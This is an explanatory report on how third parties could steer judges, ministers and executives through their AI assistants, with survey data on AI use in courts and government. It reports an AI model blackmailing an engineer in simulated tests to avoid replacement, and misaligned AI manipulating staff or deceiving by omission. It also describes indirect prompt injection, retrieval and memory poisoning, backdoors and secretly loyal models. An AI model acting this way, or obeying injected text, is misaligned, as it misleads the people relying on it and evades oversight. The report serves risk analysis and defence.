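# Targeted manipulation of decision-makers through the AI tools they use

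## How an assistant can carry someone else's influence to its user

An AI assistant is a product, built on a language model, that answers questions, summarises documents, searches, or acts for its user. Judges, officials and executives now use such assistants to get through material they would once have read themselves or handed to staff. An outsider who cannot get a meeting with a minister, and whose argument the minister would reject, may still be able to influence the minister's decisions by changing what the assistant reports.

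Steering means changing what an assistant tells its user so that the user's decision moves towards a third party's aim. It matters most for high-value users, meaning people who can affect many others or large sums of money with a single decision, such as a judge, a minister or a chief executive. For steering to work, the third party's text or setting has to reach the assistant and change its answer. The user then has to rely on that answer and make a different decision as a result. Evidence that one of these steps happens is only weak evidence that the next one does.

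In a simple example, a ministry has asked the public about a plan to shorten the river-fishing season. An adviser has five responses to get through before a meeting and asks an AI assistant to summarise them. Three respondents oppose the plan, including a tackle shop that gives figures for the trade it would lose. Two support it, and one of them has added text addressed to the AI rather than the ministry. The minister will see only the half-page note that the adviser writes from the summary.

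British departments already work in roughly this way. The transparency record for *Consult* (2025), a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes how it loads a template containing the task's instructions, inserts the public's responses and sends the result to a language model. According to DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the department is testing the tool on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a second tool, which had analysed 200,000 responses by then.

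The government knows of the problem in general terms. In October 2024 Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords what risk such attacks posed to AI processing of material from outside government, and whether anyone had detected one. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the exchange. The minister replied that the government had assessed the risk and kept it under review, and did not answer the second half of the question. The Consult record, published seven months later, lists bias, opacity, specialist vocabulary and legal process as risks, and has no entry for responses that address the model. (A transparency record is a summary, so the team may well have considered it.)

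### What the model receives

A language model does not open files or look things up in an inbox. It receives one long sequence of text and continues it. That sequence is the context: all the text a model is given before it answers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens, or word fragments, that go into the model when it generates an answer. For the adviser's request the software might assemble something like this:

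1. the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the operator of the assistant gives the model;
2. notes saved from earlier conversations, such as the adviser's preferred length for a summary;
3. the request itself, one line long;
4. the text of the five responses;
5. passages from the web or from the ministry's own document store, if the assistant has searched for background.

Fetching the passages in the last item is called retrieval. Saved notes can come from more places than a user might expect. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes Google's Gemini assistants as having a short-term memory, which holds the current conversation, and a long-term memory, which holds facts the user has saved and information from the user's files, emails and meetings.

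The adviser wrote one line of all this. Strangers wrote most of the rest.

On longer jobs, the user is further removed from the source material. Anthropic describes systems in which a main agent gives parts of a task to sub-agents, each of which may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If there were five thousand responses instead of five, the adviser would be reading a summary of summaries, and a slant picked up by a sub-agent would reach the adviser with no sign of where it came from.

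### Why instructions and data run together

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the underlying problem with one in the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch could operate the switch. In the 1980s the phone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programs prevent this in a similar way, by passing the user's text in a form that the database never executes.

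Language models have no equivalent of the second channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts what comes next from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from material to be processed. In the post's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve the application. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its owner's privileges. The post concludes that this flaw may never be completely fixed and that organisations should plan for the remaining risk.

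The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most people assumed the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of attacks in which the user is the victim. In these attacks, which they named indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the assistant reads, and the model follows them as if the user or operator had given them. They argued that feeding retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, so anyone who can get text in front of the model can try to direct it. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on mock applications built on GPT-4.

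The researchers' evidence was a set of demonstrations, and they acknowledged its limits. They tested Bing Chat on pages stored on their own machines rather than planting anything on the public web. They did not measure how often an attack worked or study whether users believed the results. The paper therefore showed that the second step, a changed answer, was possible, but not how often it happens or whether anybody decides differently because of it.

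Developers have since tried to teach models the distinction that the architecture lacks. The software labels each part of the context by source, such as system, user or tool output, and training rewards the model for ranking the sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should give priority to the higher level. Because models learn this ranking through training, they can fail to follow it.

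Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well several models internally distinguish text labelled as the user's from text labelled as coming from other sources, such as tools. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave it text written the way users write but labelled as tool output. In one model, the classifier scored that text as about 88% user and 9% tool output, so the style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

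None of this means that any stray sentence takes over an assistant. In the agent tests by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injected commands worked at most 2% of the time on every model except one small one, where the figure was 26%. The most likely result of the odd text in the adviser's fifth document is that a good current assistant ignores it. But the adviser is relying on the model's training to produce that result, and nothing in the design guarantees it. (Systems that try to keep instructions and data apart from the outside do exist, with costs of their own.)

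Developers can't simply train a model to disregard every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. An adviser might, for example, attach the ministry's style guide and ask for a note that complies with it.

### Four places where influence can enter

The consultation response is an example of the first kind of entry point, material that someone gives the assistant to read. Other examples are CVs, court filings, tenders, emails and calendar invitations. Outsiders are entitled to send all of these, so the third party does not need to break into a system. Nassi and colleagues reached Gemini assistants through emails, shared documents and meeting invitations, and users triggered the attack by asking an everyday question about messages or appointments.

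An outsider can also influence an assistant through the sources it finds for itself. Suppose all five responses are clean, but the adviser adds, "and check what else has been published on this". Retrieval poisoning is the placing of false or slanted passages where an assistant's retrieval will find them, whether on the open web or in an internal document store. The passages may contain hidden instructions, but they don't have to. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-R1 correctly picked the best of several products on its specifications, then switched to a worse one when the experimenters added false signs that it was popular. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not have prevented this, because the added text contained no commands. The model weighed the evidence as asked, but some of that evidence was false. There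 is no sharp line between this method and ordinary lobbying or search-engine marketing, so where it becomes manipulation is partly a matter of judgement.

A third way in is through the assistant's memory or its user's account. Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store a false fact or preference that affects later conversations. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant with a simple store of notes, used injected text to make it save part of that text there, and then reset it. The assistant behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation, when it read the note and came back under the attacker's control. Account takeover is an older method with a similar result, since an attacker who gains the user's sign-in or session also gains the assistant, its history and its settings. In the fishing example, the assistant might have a note, saved a month earlier, that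 this adviser wants objections kept brief, and checking the five responses for odd text would not reveal it.

Finally, influence can enter through the model itself or through the company that runs it, the operator. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only under a chosen condition, such as the mention of a particular firm. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, warns in a presentation that tampering with about 0.001% of training data can be enough to cause failures, and that openly published models carry a particular risk of backdoors. An operator has less need of a backdoor because it writes the system prompt and can slant every answer by adding a sentence there. If it does so for its own ends, the operator is the third party. Either method can reach all the assistant's users, though a condition in the backdoor or the prompt can limit it to a few.

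### What the adviser would and would not see

Suppose the text in the fifth document does work. The summary could then go wrong in any of five ways.

| Form of steering | The summary of the five responses | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | leaves out the tackle shop's figures for lost trade | reading the tackle shop's response |
| Emphasis | spends a paragraph on one supporter and a sentence on the other four respondents | comparing the summary with all five |
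| Ranking | lists the two supporters first, as the most substantial responses | asking what the order rests on, then reading |
| Framing | calls the objections "concerns about the transition" | reading the objections in their own words |
| False fact | reports that four of the five support the plan | counting |

Of these forms, only the last needs a false statement, and it is the easiest to catch. Greshake and colleagues produced several of them on Bing Chat. They made it summarise search results wrongly, answer political questions with a chosen slant, leave out a named newspaper, and deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In the newspaper case, the assistant also ran its own searches for material to discredit the newspaper, and cited an article that did not support the point. To a user who did not open the links, the assistant would have appeared to have checked its claims.

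The adviser sees the request, five file names, and a fluent half-page, perhaps with references. They usually don't see the system prompt, the saved notes or the text as the software extracted it. Opening the fifth document may not help, because a file can contain text that the screen does not display. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of the instructions to AI systems it found on web pages were in parts of the page that a browser does not show. Courts have found similar hidden text in filings. The assistant might flag the odd passage to the adviser. If it doesn't, the adviser can't tell a steered summary from a clean one by looking at it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them more likely to accept either.

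Ordinary errors make manipulation even harder to detect. When the Department for Transport compared its tool with human analysts who had worked separately, the tool on its own found about 75% of the themes that the humans had found. Objections therefore often go missing by accident, and an adviser who noticed a missing one would have little reason to suspect tampering. The department has staff read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes before the tool applies it. This is a good way to check whether a widely held view has dropped out, but the sample will probably miss a single doctored response among thousands.

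### Neighbouring problems

Much of the research on prompt injection concerns harms other than steering, so its numbers do not automatically apply to steering. NIST's (2025) taxonomy separates attacks that make a system unavailable, attacks on privacy, and attacks on integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of the system's output. Steering falls under integrity, where NIST notes that the changes can be too subtle for the user to notice.

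Data theft is a privacy matter. If the text in the fifth document caused the assistant to send the adviser's draft to a stranger, the breach would be serious, but it might not change the minister's decision. Theft can help an attacker steer the adviser later, by showing what the adviser is working on.

Unauthorised actions are a more similar problem, since they also come from a model following the wrong instructions. Nassi and colleagues made assistants delete calendar events and switch on a boiler. Such actions leave traces that a person can find, and a company can require confirmation first, as Google did for sensitive actions after the researchers reported their results. Writing a summary is not sensitive in that sense, and the user has asked for it, so there is no natural point for the software to stop and ask for confirmation.

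Mass propaganda aims to shift many people a little, while steering, as used here, aims at a particular decision and the few people who will make it. Both can use the same technique. Greshake and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks from those aimed at the recipients of one email or at people searching for one topic. A web page about an obscure point in a pending planning appeal may have almost no readers apart from the inspector's assistant.

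## Threat models: who would do this and what must go right for them

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want, what access they have and what they would have to do to succeed. Published threat models cover only parts of how someone could manipulate a decision-maker through an AI assistant. Security researchers mostly stop their analysis once the assistant misbehaves, while people who write about influence tend to start from an assistant that already serves someone other than its user. Neither group pays much attention to whether the assistant's behavior then changes the decision.

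### Who would want to do it

People who were already going to respond to the fishing consultation can attack it most easily. Litigants and vendors bidding for a contract are in a similar position, because they have to submit documents too. All of them have a stake in one particular decision and a right to submit text to whoever is reading. Their weakness is that their name is on the document. A competitor of the vendor has much the same motive but usually no right to add anything to the vendor's tender, so it depends on what the assistant finds when it searches, such as reviews and trade articles.

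Foreign states have wider aims and more patience. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rate states as the most likely to try to secretly tamper with advanced AI models. States have money, a stock of undisclosed software flaws, and the means to recruit people inside AI companies. The risk of being identified by the victim deters them, since it would harm their diplomatic relations and might bring retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne list several possible results of tampering, including briefings to policymakers that favour an adversary's interests. Liav Caspi, who served in an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that a successful prompt injection could bias decisions and was "like having a spy in your ranks". Caspi co-founded a security company, and he was warning of a risk rather than reporting a case.

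An insider at the supplier may be able to change the model or its system prompt directly. Banerjee and Aarne think this is moderately likely. The threat of prosecution deters most employees, but executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a powerful person could have AI systems built that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to that person.

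A secret loyalty differs from an ordinary backdoor. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances one party's interests under flexible conditions, without anyone having to specify its actions in advance. This flexibility is useful for steering decisions because an insider can't know two years ahead what a minister will ask. The paper reports on narrow versions of such loyalties trained into test models.

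Whoever controls an assistant may be able to manipulate its users without tampering with anything. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who delegate decisions to an assistant also delegate them to the wishes of its "actual controller". A malicious controller needs only small nudges, which the paper notes might be legal, might break no terms of service and might be hard even to recognise. A ministry that rents its assistant from a company is trusting that company on every subject, including how the government should regulate that company.

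The last possible attacker is the AI system itself. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that has acquired goals its developers didn't intend. The company that built it uses it internally, and the system manipulates the staff to get its restrictions lifted. The researchers argue that such a system would probably try this and would probably succeed unless the company had prepared for it, and that the results could be catastrophic.

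There is better evidence that a model would try to manipulate a decision-maker than that it would succeed. In one set of simulated scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer 84% of the time to avoid being replaced. Dassanayake and colleagues base their case that such attempts could succeed mainly on trends in how persuasive models are, and they concede that the systems of July 2025, when they wrote, were unlikely to manage an advanced attack. Models have improved a great deal since, so that concession is a poor guide to current systems. Among the methods they list is "implicit deception", creating a false belief by leaving out contrary evidence, which they say may look exactly like ordinary help. This is the same omission problem as in the fishing summary, except that no outsider is involved.

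In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic considered whether models that governments use heavily might manipulate their decisions, either because the models pursue dangerous goals or because they make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. The research group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and lists eight pathways to harm, including "decision sabotage within major governments". Anthropic, which sells the model, rated the overall risk from all the pathways together as "very low but not negligible".

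### How far the technical models go

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, give a detailed account of the technical side. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a form of malicious software, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven stages:

1. initial access, when the instructions get into the model's context;
2. privilege escalation, when they get the model to do things it would normally refuse;
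3. reconnaissance, when the injected text has the model probe what files and tools it can reach;
4. persistence, when the instructions lodge in memory or in a document store;
5. command and control, when the attacker sends new instructions from outside;
6. lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other users or programs;
7. actions on objective, meaning the theft or other damage that the attacker wanted.

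Attackers can skip or combine stages. Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each one went through. They found that attacks had involved more stages over time, and that at least 15 had four or more, though the paper also gives this figure as 21.

Steering can take far fewer stages than that. Brodt and colleagues note that initial access may be enough when the injected text asks for something the model would do under normal conditions. In a summary, for example, an attacker can get one respondent's view placed above another's without breaking the model's safety training. Persistence would be useful to someone who wants to influence a minister for a year, but the other middle stages matter mostly for theft.

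This model becomes much less useful at the seventh stage. Brodt and colleagues list stolen data, phishing messages, physical effects, financial loss and attackers running their own code, but not a changed human decision. The outcome is simply a manipulated answer in only two of the 36 entries. Another of their cases shows how much easier an attack is when it doesn't depend on a human decision. In November 2024 someone used role-playing to get $47,000 out of a cryptocurrency wallet that an AI agent controlled. An attacker who manipulates a summary of a fishing consultation gains nothing unless someone reads it, believes it and acts on it.

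### The path as a product of probabilities

So for steering, five things have to happen in turn. Because each one requires the one before it, the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities (the bar means "given that"):

P(changed decision) = P(reach) × P(effect | reach) × P(survival | effect) × P(reliance | survival) × P(change | reliance)

The table applies this to the text in the fifth consultation response. All of the figures are invented.

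| Link | What has to happen | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The adviser gives the response to the assistant, and the software passes the added text to the model | 0.5 |
| Effect | The model acts on the text instead of ignoring it | 0.3 |
| Survival | The slant is still there in the finished summary, after any filter or later rewriting | 0.6 |
| Reliance | The adviser writes the minister's note from the summary without checking the responses | 0.3 |
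| Change | The minister shortens the season, and with an accurate note would not have | 0.2 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0054, or about 1 in 185, even though no single link is below 0.2. It is very sensitive to the figure for effect. Changing that figure to 0.02, the ceiling Ye and colleagues found for ordinary commands on nearly every model, lowers the product to 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,800. But they tested commands to leak data, and a model that resists those may still be vulnerable to slanted evidence. Measured success rates vary widely with the model and the kind of attack.

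Gabriel and colleagues give several reasons to expect high reliance. People accept claims more readily from a source that seems expert, they are likely to overestimate how much a fluent system knows, and automation bias may lead them to treat an assistant as a neutral part of the background. Some of this rests on research into how people influence each other, which Gabriel and colleagues say applies only if the same mechanisms carry over to assistants. Experiments in which people use slanted assistants are better evidence about reliance.

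The change link is easy to overstate. If the minister was going to shorten the season anyway, the attacker gains nothing, even if everything else worked. It's also the hardest link to observe. Gabriel and colleagues warn that often nobody will be able to tell whether an attempt at influence succeeded, since a person's beliefs and actions usually have several causes.

Because the total is the product of the links, halving any one of them halves the total. A better-trained model that lowers effect from 0.3 to 0.15 reduces the total to 0.0027. An adviser who becomes half as likely to skip the originals reduces it by the same amount, so a department can start with whichever halving is cheapest. Subtracting a fixed amount helps more when the link is smaller. Taking 0.1 off the change link halves the total, while taking 0.1 off survival reduces it by only a sixth.

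Some adversaries secure certain links with almost no effort. A litigant can be fairly sure of reach if the court's staff put every filing through an assistant. An insider who writes the system prompt has reach and most of effect. Setting both to 1 and leaving the rest of the table unchanged gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036, nearly seven times the original figure. If the model itself is the adversary, survival is also close to certain, but the product must then be multiplied by the chance that the model has such an aim, which nobody can estimate well.

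### Why the links are not independent

The formula is exact as long as each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. In practice, people measure the steps separately. One team tests how often models follow instructions in hidden text, and another tests how often people accept bad advice. Multiplying the two averages ignores the condition that makes the formula exact.

Multiplying averages can give a total that is wrong by a fair amount. Suppose half of the adviser's days are rushed. On a rushed day there is a 0.9 chance that the adviser gives all the responses to the assistant and a 0.5 chance that they rely on whatever summary they have. On a quiet day both chances are 0.1. The averages across all days are 0.5 for reach and 0.3 for reliance, the same as in the table. But nine in ten of the assistant's summaries come from rushed days, so the chance of reliance given reach is 0.46. The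 total rises from 0.0054 to about 0.0083, even though the averages are unchanged.

Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A false claim that four of the five respondents support the plan would probably move the minister more than a change of emphasis would, but the adviser would also be more likely to catch it.

An attacker who can choose among targets will prefer an overworked adviser and a decision that is already close, which makes several steps of the attack more likely to succeed. The average risk across all users will therefore understate the risk to the people an attacker picks.

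If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.0054 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 42%. But attempts that used similar text on the same assistant would not be independent, because a model that ignores the text once will probably ignore it again. Each attempt also gives someone another chance to notice.

### Targeting one person or influencing many

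The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced models in the EU, defines harmful manipulation to include the targeting of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The economics of targeting these two groups are quite different, though.

A mass influence campaign that shifts one reader in a thousand changes about a thousand minds among a million readers, which could matter in a close election but hardly anywhere else. An attempt to steer one official usually fails, but occasionally it secures the whole decision. If a contract is worth £10 million in profit to the winning bidder, an attempt has an expected value of £54,000 on the invented figures above. But if there is a 5% chance that someone finds the text, and discovery would cost the bidder £2 million in lost business, the expected loss is £100,000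 and the attempt isn't worth making. For a bidder with a reputation to protect, the risk of exposure may do more to prevent steering than any property of the model.

Targeting also takes more knowledge than a mass campaign. The attacker has to know which decision is open, when it will be made, what the assistant will read and what would sway the person making it. Public bodies routinely publish some of this, such as the subject and deadline of a consultation, and the transparency record for Consult explains how the tool handles responses. What would sway a given minister is harder to find out, unless the attacker has taken over an account and can read its history. Gabriel and colleagues observe that users may disclose more and more about themselves as assistants become more personal, so the company that runs the assistant may already know. A mass campaign can do without most of this knowledge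 and target whatever a large audience already reads.

Whether a narrow target lowers the risk of exposure depends on the method. Banerjee and Aarne regard a general political slant in a model as the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects. They are more concerned about a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as signs of an American software project and the name of a particular company. A developer's tests might never combine the two. A narrow target is therefore safer than a broad one for someone who tampers with a model. It is riskier for someone who plants text, because the text stays on file and, if it favours one respondent out of five, there are few suspects.

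The distinction between manipulating one minister and manipulating the whole public may weaken as more people use the same few assistants. Gabriel and colleagues raise the possibility that one assistant, or a handful, could guide the behaviour of very many people. Whoever controlled such an assistant could target both the minister and the public.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think steering is a poor way to influence people. Lobbying is legal, and lobbyists can hear objections and answer them. Someone paying a bribe knows who is receiving it and what they are supposed to do in return. Ordinary phishing, which tricks a user into handing over a password, can produce documents or money without changing anybody's mind. Senior people also have several advisers, so if one note contains an odd claim, the others might notice it.

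Banerjee and Aarne take tampering very seriously, but they also provide some of the best support for this view. They leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main adversaries because ransomware and data theft pay better. They consider someone who slants the models that investment firms use and then trades on the result, but judge that this would not be lucrative enough because the effect of a model's output on trades is unpredictable, the timing has to be right, and regulators look out for unusual trading. They also suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers so that staff can use one to check another.

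The argument about money holds for attacks on the model itself, which take technical skill and sometimes an accomplice at the company, but not for a bidder who is already writing a 200-page tender. The extra work is trivial for that bidder, whose main risk is disqualification.

Steering also overlaps with other methods of influence more than the sceptic suggests. A lobbyist who sends a ministry a briefing paper is already supplying text that an assistant may read, and phishing is one way to take over the account that the assistant runs in. Bribery is still surer when the official is willing. But unlike an adviser who has been steered without knowing it, an official who is offered a bribe knows what the briber wants and can refuse, report it, or confess years later.

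How much protection several advisers give depends on whether they check separately. Suppose three advisers each have a 0.3 chance of accepting a slanted summary without reading the original responses. If they act independently, the chance that all three accept it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If each assumes that one of the others has read them, the chance could stay close to 0.3. Writing three summaries with the same assistant may not help, since the same text could slant all of them. Using models from several developers would reduce this problem, but it would help less against false evidence, such as invented sales figures, that any competent model would take into account.

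The sceptic is probably right about the decisions that get the most attention. Many people handle a national budget, including opponents who have read the papers and want to find a mistake. Most official decisions get far less scrutiny. An official who has to cut forty bids to a shortlist of five may be working alone from summaries, and the thirty-five losing bidders may never see the summaries of their bids.

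## Surveys and public records of how decision-makers use AI tools

Someone can steer a judge or minister through an AI assistant only if that official or their staff use it. Evidence about use therefore bears mainly on reach, the first of the five links. There is a good deal of this evidence for judges. For ministers, there are a few disclosures and a longer list of software licences. Many surveys of executives come from companies that sell AI.

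### Judges in the United States

The most careful survey covers the US federal courts. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 502 judges, randomly sampled from 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026), and 112 (22.3%) responded. They first asked how often each judge used twelve products "in your work as a judge", including ChatGPT and the AI research tool in the legal database Westlaw. About 62% of respondents had used at least one, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly.

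A later question listed tasks instead of products, and 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of them had just reported using one of the products, three of them every week. The share of non-users was therefore about 12 percentage points higher than in the earlier question, although both were part of the same five-minute questionnaire. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot, or use the tools too rarely to count it. The survey also didn't define "AI", so some judges may not think of a Westlaw search as AI.

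The stated margin of error, about 9 points either way, accounts only for random sampling error, not for the 390 judges who never replied. The true share of AI users in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those judges used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey doesn't show whether enthusiasts or sceptics were more willing to answer.

The risk of steering depends more on what judges use AI for than on how many use it. The most common task was legal research, at 30%, and the most common tool was Westlaw's. A litigant can't easily insert a passage into a database of published cases, but litigants do write their own filings. Some 32% of the judges used AI to review, search, summarise or analyse documents or to prepare timelines. That figure is a better guide than the 62% total to how many judges use AI in ways that could expose a model to text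 written by a party.

Few judges reported using AI in deciding cases. Five said they used it to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them. The published figure for "decision making" is 10.9%, but that category also includes preparing questions for a hearing. Practice may have changed since then. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges trying AI for jury instructions and procedural histories, and one magistrate judge who used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

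### Judges in Brazil and elsewhere

Brazil's courts build AI into their own systems, so the evidence on their AI use consists largely of lists of software projects. *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), an inventory by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, lists 157 projects in 43 courts. Of these, 92 were in regular use, 128 had begun in 2024 or 2025, and 120 had judges among their intended users.

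Fifty-eight of the projects connect to PJe, an electronic case system. A connected tool may read a filing without anyone deciding to upload it. The courts had classed 108 projects as low risk and had not yet assessed 40. An inventory can't show how often people open a tool, and a project in regular use might serve a whole state or only one office.

A companion survey, CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), collected answers from 51 courts, including the labour courts, which use the tool Galileu. Twelve relied on personal accounts for their AI, half of them free ones. Only 16 automatically recorded the use of generative AI in rulings, and 23 had no formal guidance on personal use. IT staff, who filled in 78% of the forms, are well placed to know what their court has licensed but not what judges type into private accounts.

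*Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports newer council data, from December 2026, showing that judges' use of AI has risen sharply but only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose it. This suggests that the parties mostly don't know about it. Courts must log the use internally, but telling the parties is optional, according to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026). Counting the rulings that mention AI would therefore greatly understate how many judges used it.

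In November 2026, the Superior Court of Justice, one of Brazil's highest courts, was preparing to train its judges on Logos, a system that produces case reports and draft decisions (Bonin, 2026, *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*). A lower-court judge in São Paulo told Galf that he had accepted a move to a civil court only because he was willing to use AI on its enormous, repetitive caseload (Galf, 2026, *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*).

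The most quoted global figure is much weaker evidence. UNESCO (2024) found that 44% of the "judicial operators" in its survey used tools such as ChatGPT for work, and that 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training. The term includes prosecutors and lawyers (Tse, 2024, *UNESCO Draft Guidelines for AI use in Courts and Tribunals for Comments*), so the 44% does not describe judges alone. The figure is also old. DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) dates the survey to late 2023, yet UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, still uses the figure to describe what people "already" do.

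### Aides

In October 2025, two US federal judges explained to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee how they had issued orders full of errors that summer. A law school intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and a law clerk in Mississippi had used the search assistant Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had reached the public docket before the usual review, and both withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes.

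Both cases show that text from an aide's AI assistant can end up in a court order, although nobody had tampered with either tool. They also show why asking judges only about their own use isn't enough, since a judge whose clerk does the research with AI can truthfully answer "never".

Judges surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues reported that their staff used AI somewhat more than the judges themselves did, and 40% said that staff used it for legal research. These reports are second-hand, and several respondents wrote that they didn't know what their staff did. One judge used no AI tools but had a spouse who used them and passed on the findings.

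Staff also have reasons not to disclose that they use AI. A fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, and one wrote that anyone caught using it would probably lose their job. CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* observes that people who are unsure whether they may use a tool tend not to mention that they have. Jaitley and colleagues likewise expect judges to under-report their staff's use more often than they over-report it. If so, AI use in chambers is higher than the published figures, though nobody has measured by how much.

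Aides are attractive targets for the same reason. In the fishing consultation, the minister never uses the AI assistant, so a survey of ministers would record no exposure.

### Ministers, officials and armed forces

No survey of ministers is comparable to the one of federal judges. In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT exchanges from the UK's then technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. The minister had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts to appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The department said that using ChatGPT did not replace advice from officials. Most of the questions were harmless, but the one about small businesses concerned a problem that the minister's own department was responsible for. A slanted list of causes could have affected which remedies the minister thought worth asking officials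 about.

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After criticism, a spokesperson said that no sensitive information went into the tools, which addresses concerns about leaks but not about slanted advice.

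Two disclosures can't show how commonly decision-makers use AI tools, especially since one depended on a journalist thinking to ask and the other on a politician choosing to talk.

Licences are easier to trace than actual use. In August 2025 the US government's purchasing agency made deals for OpenAI and Anthropic to offer their assistants to federal agencies for a dollar. The following month, the House of Representatives announced a rollout of Microsoft's Copilot to its members and staff. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform called GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model, to a workforce of about three million. Such purchases determine which company's assistant many officials can use, but they don't show how much officials use it. When the UK's Department for Business and Trade checked the logs of a 1,000-licence Copilot trial in late 2024, it found a little over one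 action per user per working day. Writing emails and summarising meetings were among the most popular tasks.

### Executives

The best independent figures for executives come from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), for which Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but the average was only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all. That is enough time to summarise the papers for a board meeting, but the hours alone don't show whether executives used AI for that or for polishing emails.

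In a 2025 survey of 300 US executives for SAP, which sells business software with built-in AI, 44% said they would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned. This appears to be evidence about the last link, a changed decision, which hardly any other survey covers. But SAP benefits if executives believe their competitors already trust AI, and the respondents were describing what they would do rather than anything they had done.

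### How close the tool comes to the decision

| Use | US federal judges (Jaitley and colleagues) | Brazilian court projects (CNJ) | Example from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 16.4% draft or edit documents of any kind; 1.8% draft documents filed in cases | 56 | officials' emails |
| Summarising | 31.8%, together with searching and analysing documents | 69 | notes of meetings |
| Research | 30.0% | 37, for search by meaning | the technology secretary's question about small businesses |
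| Recommendation | 4.5% to inform decisions; 1.8% to make them | no separate category | the Swedish prime minister's second opinions |

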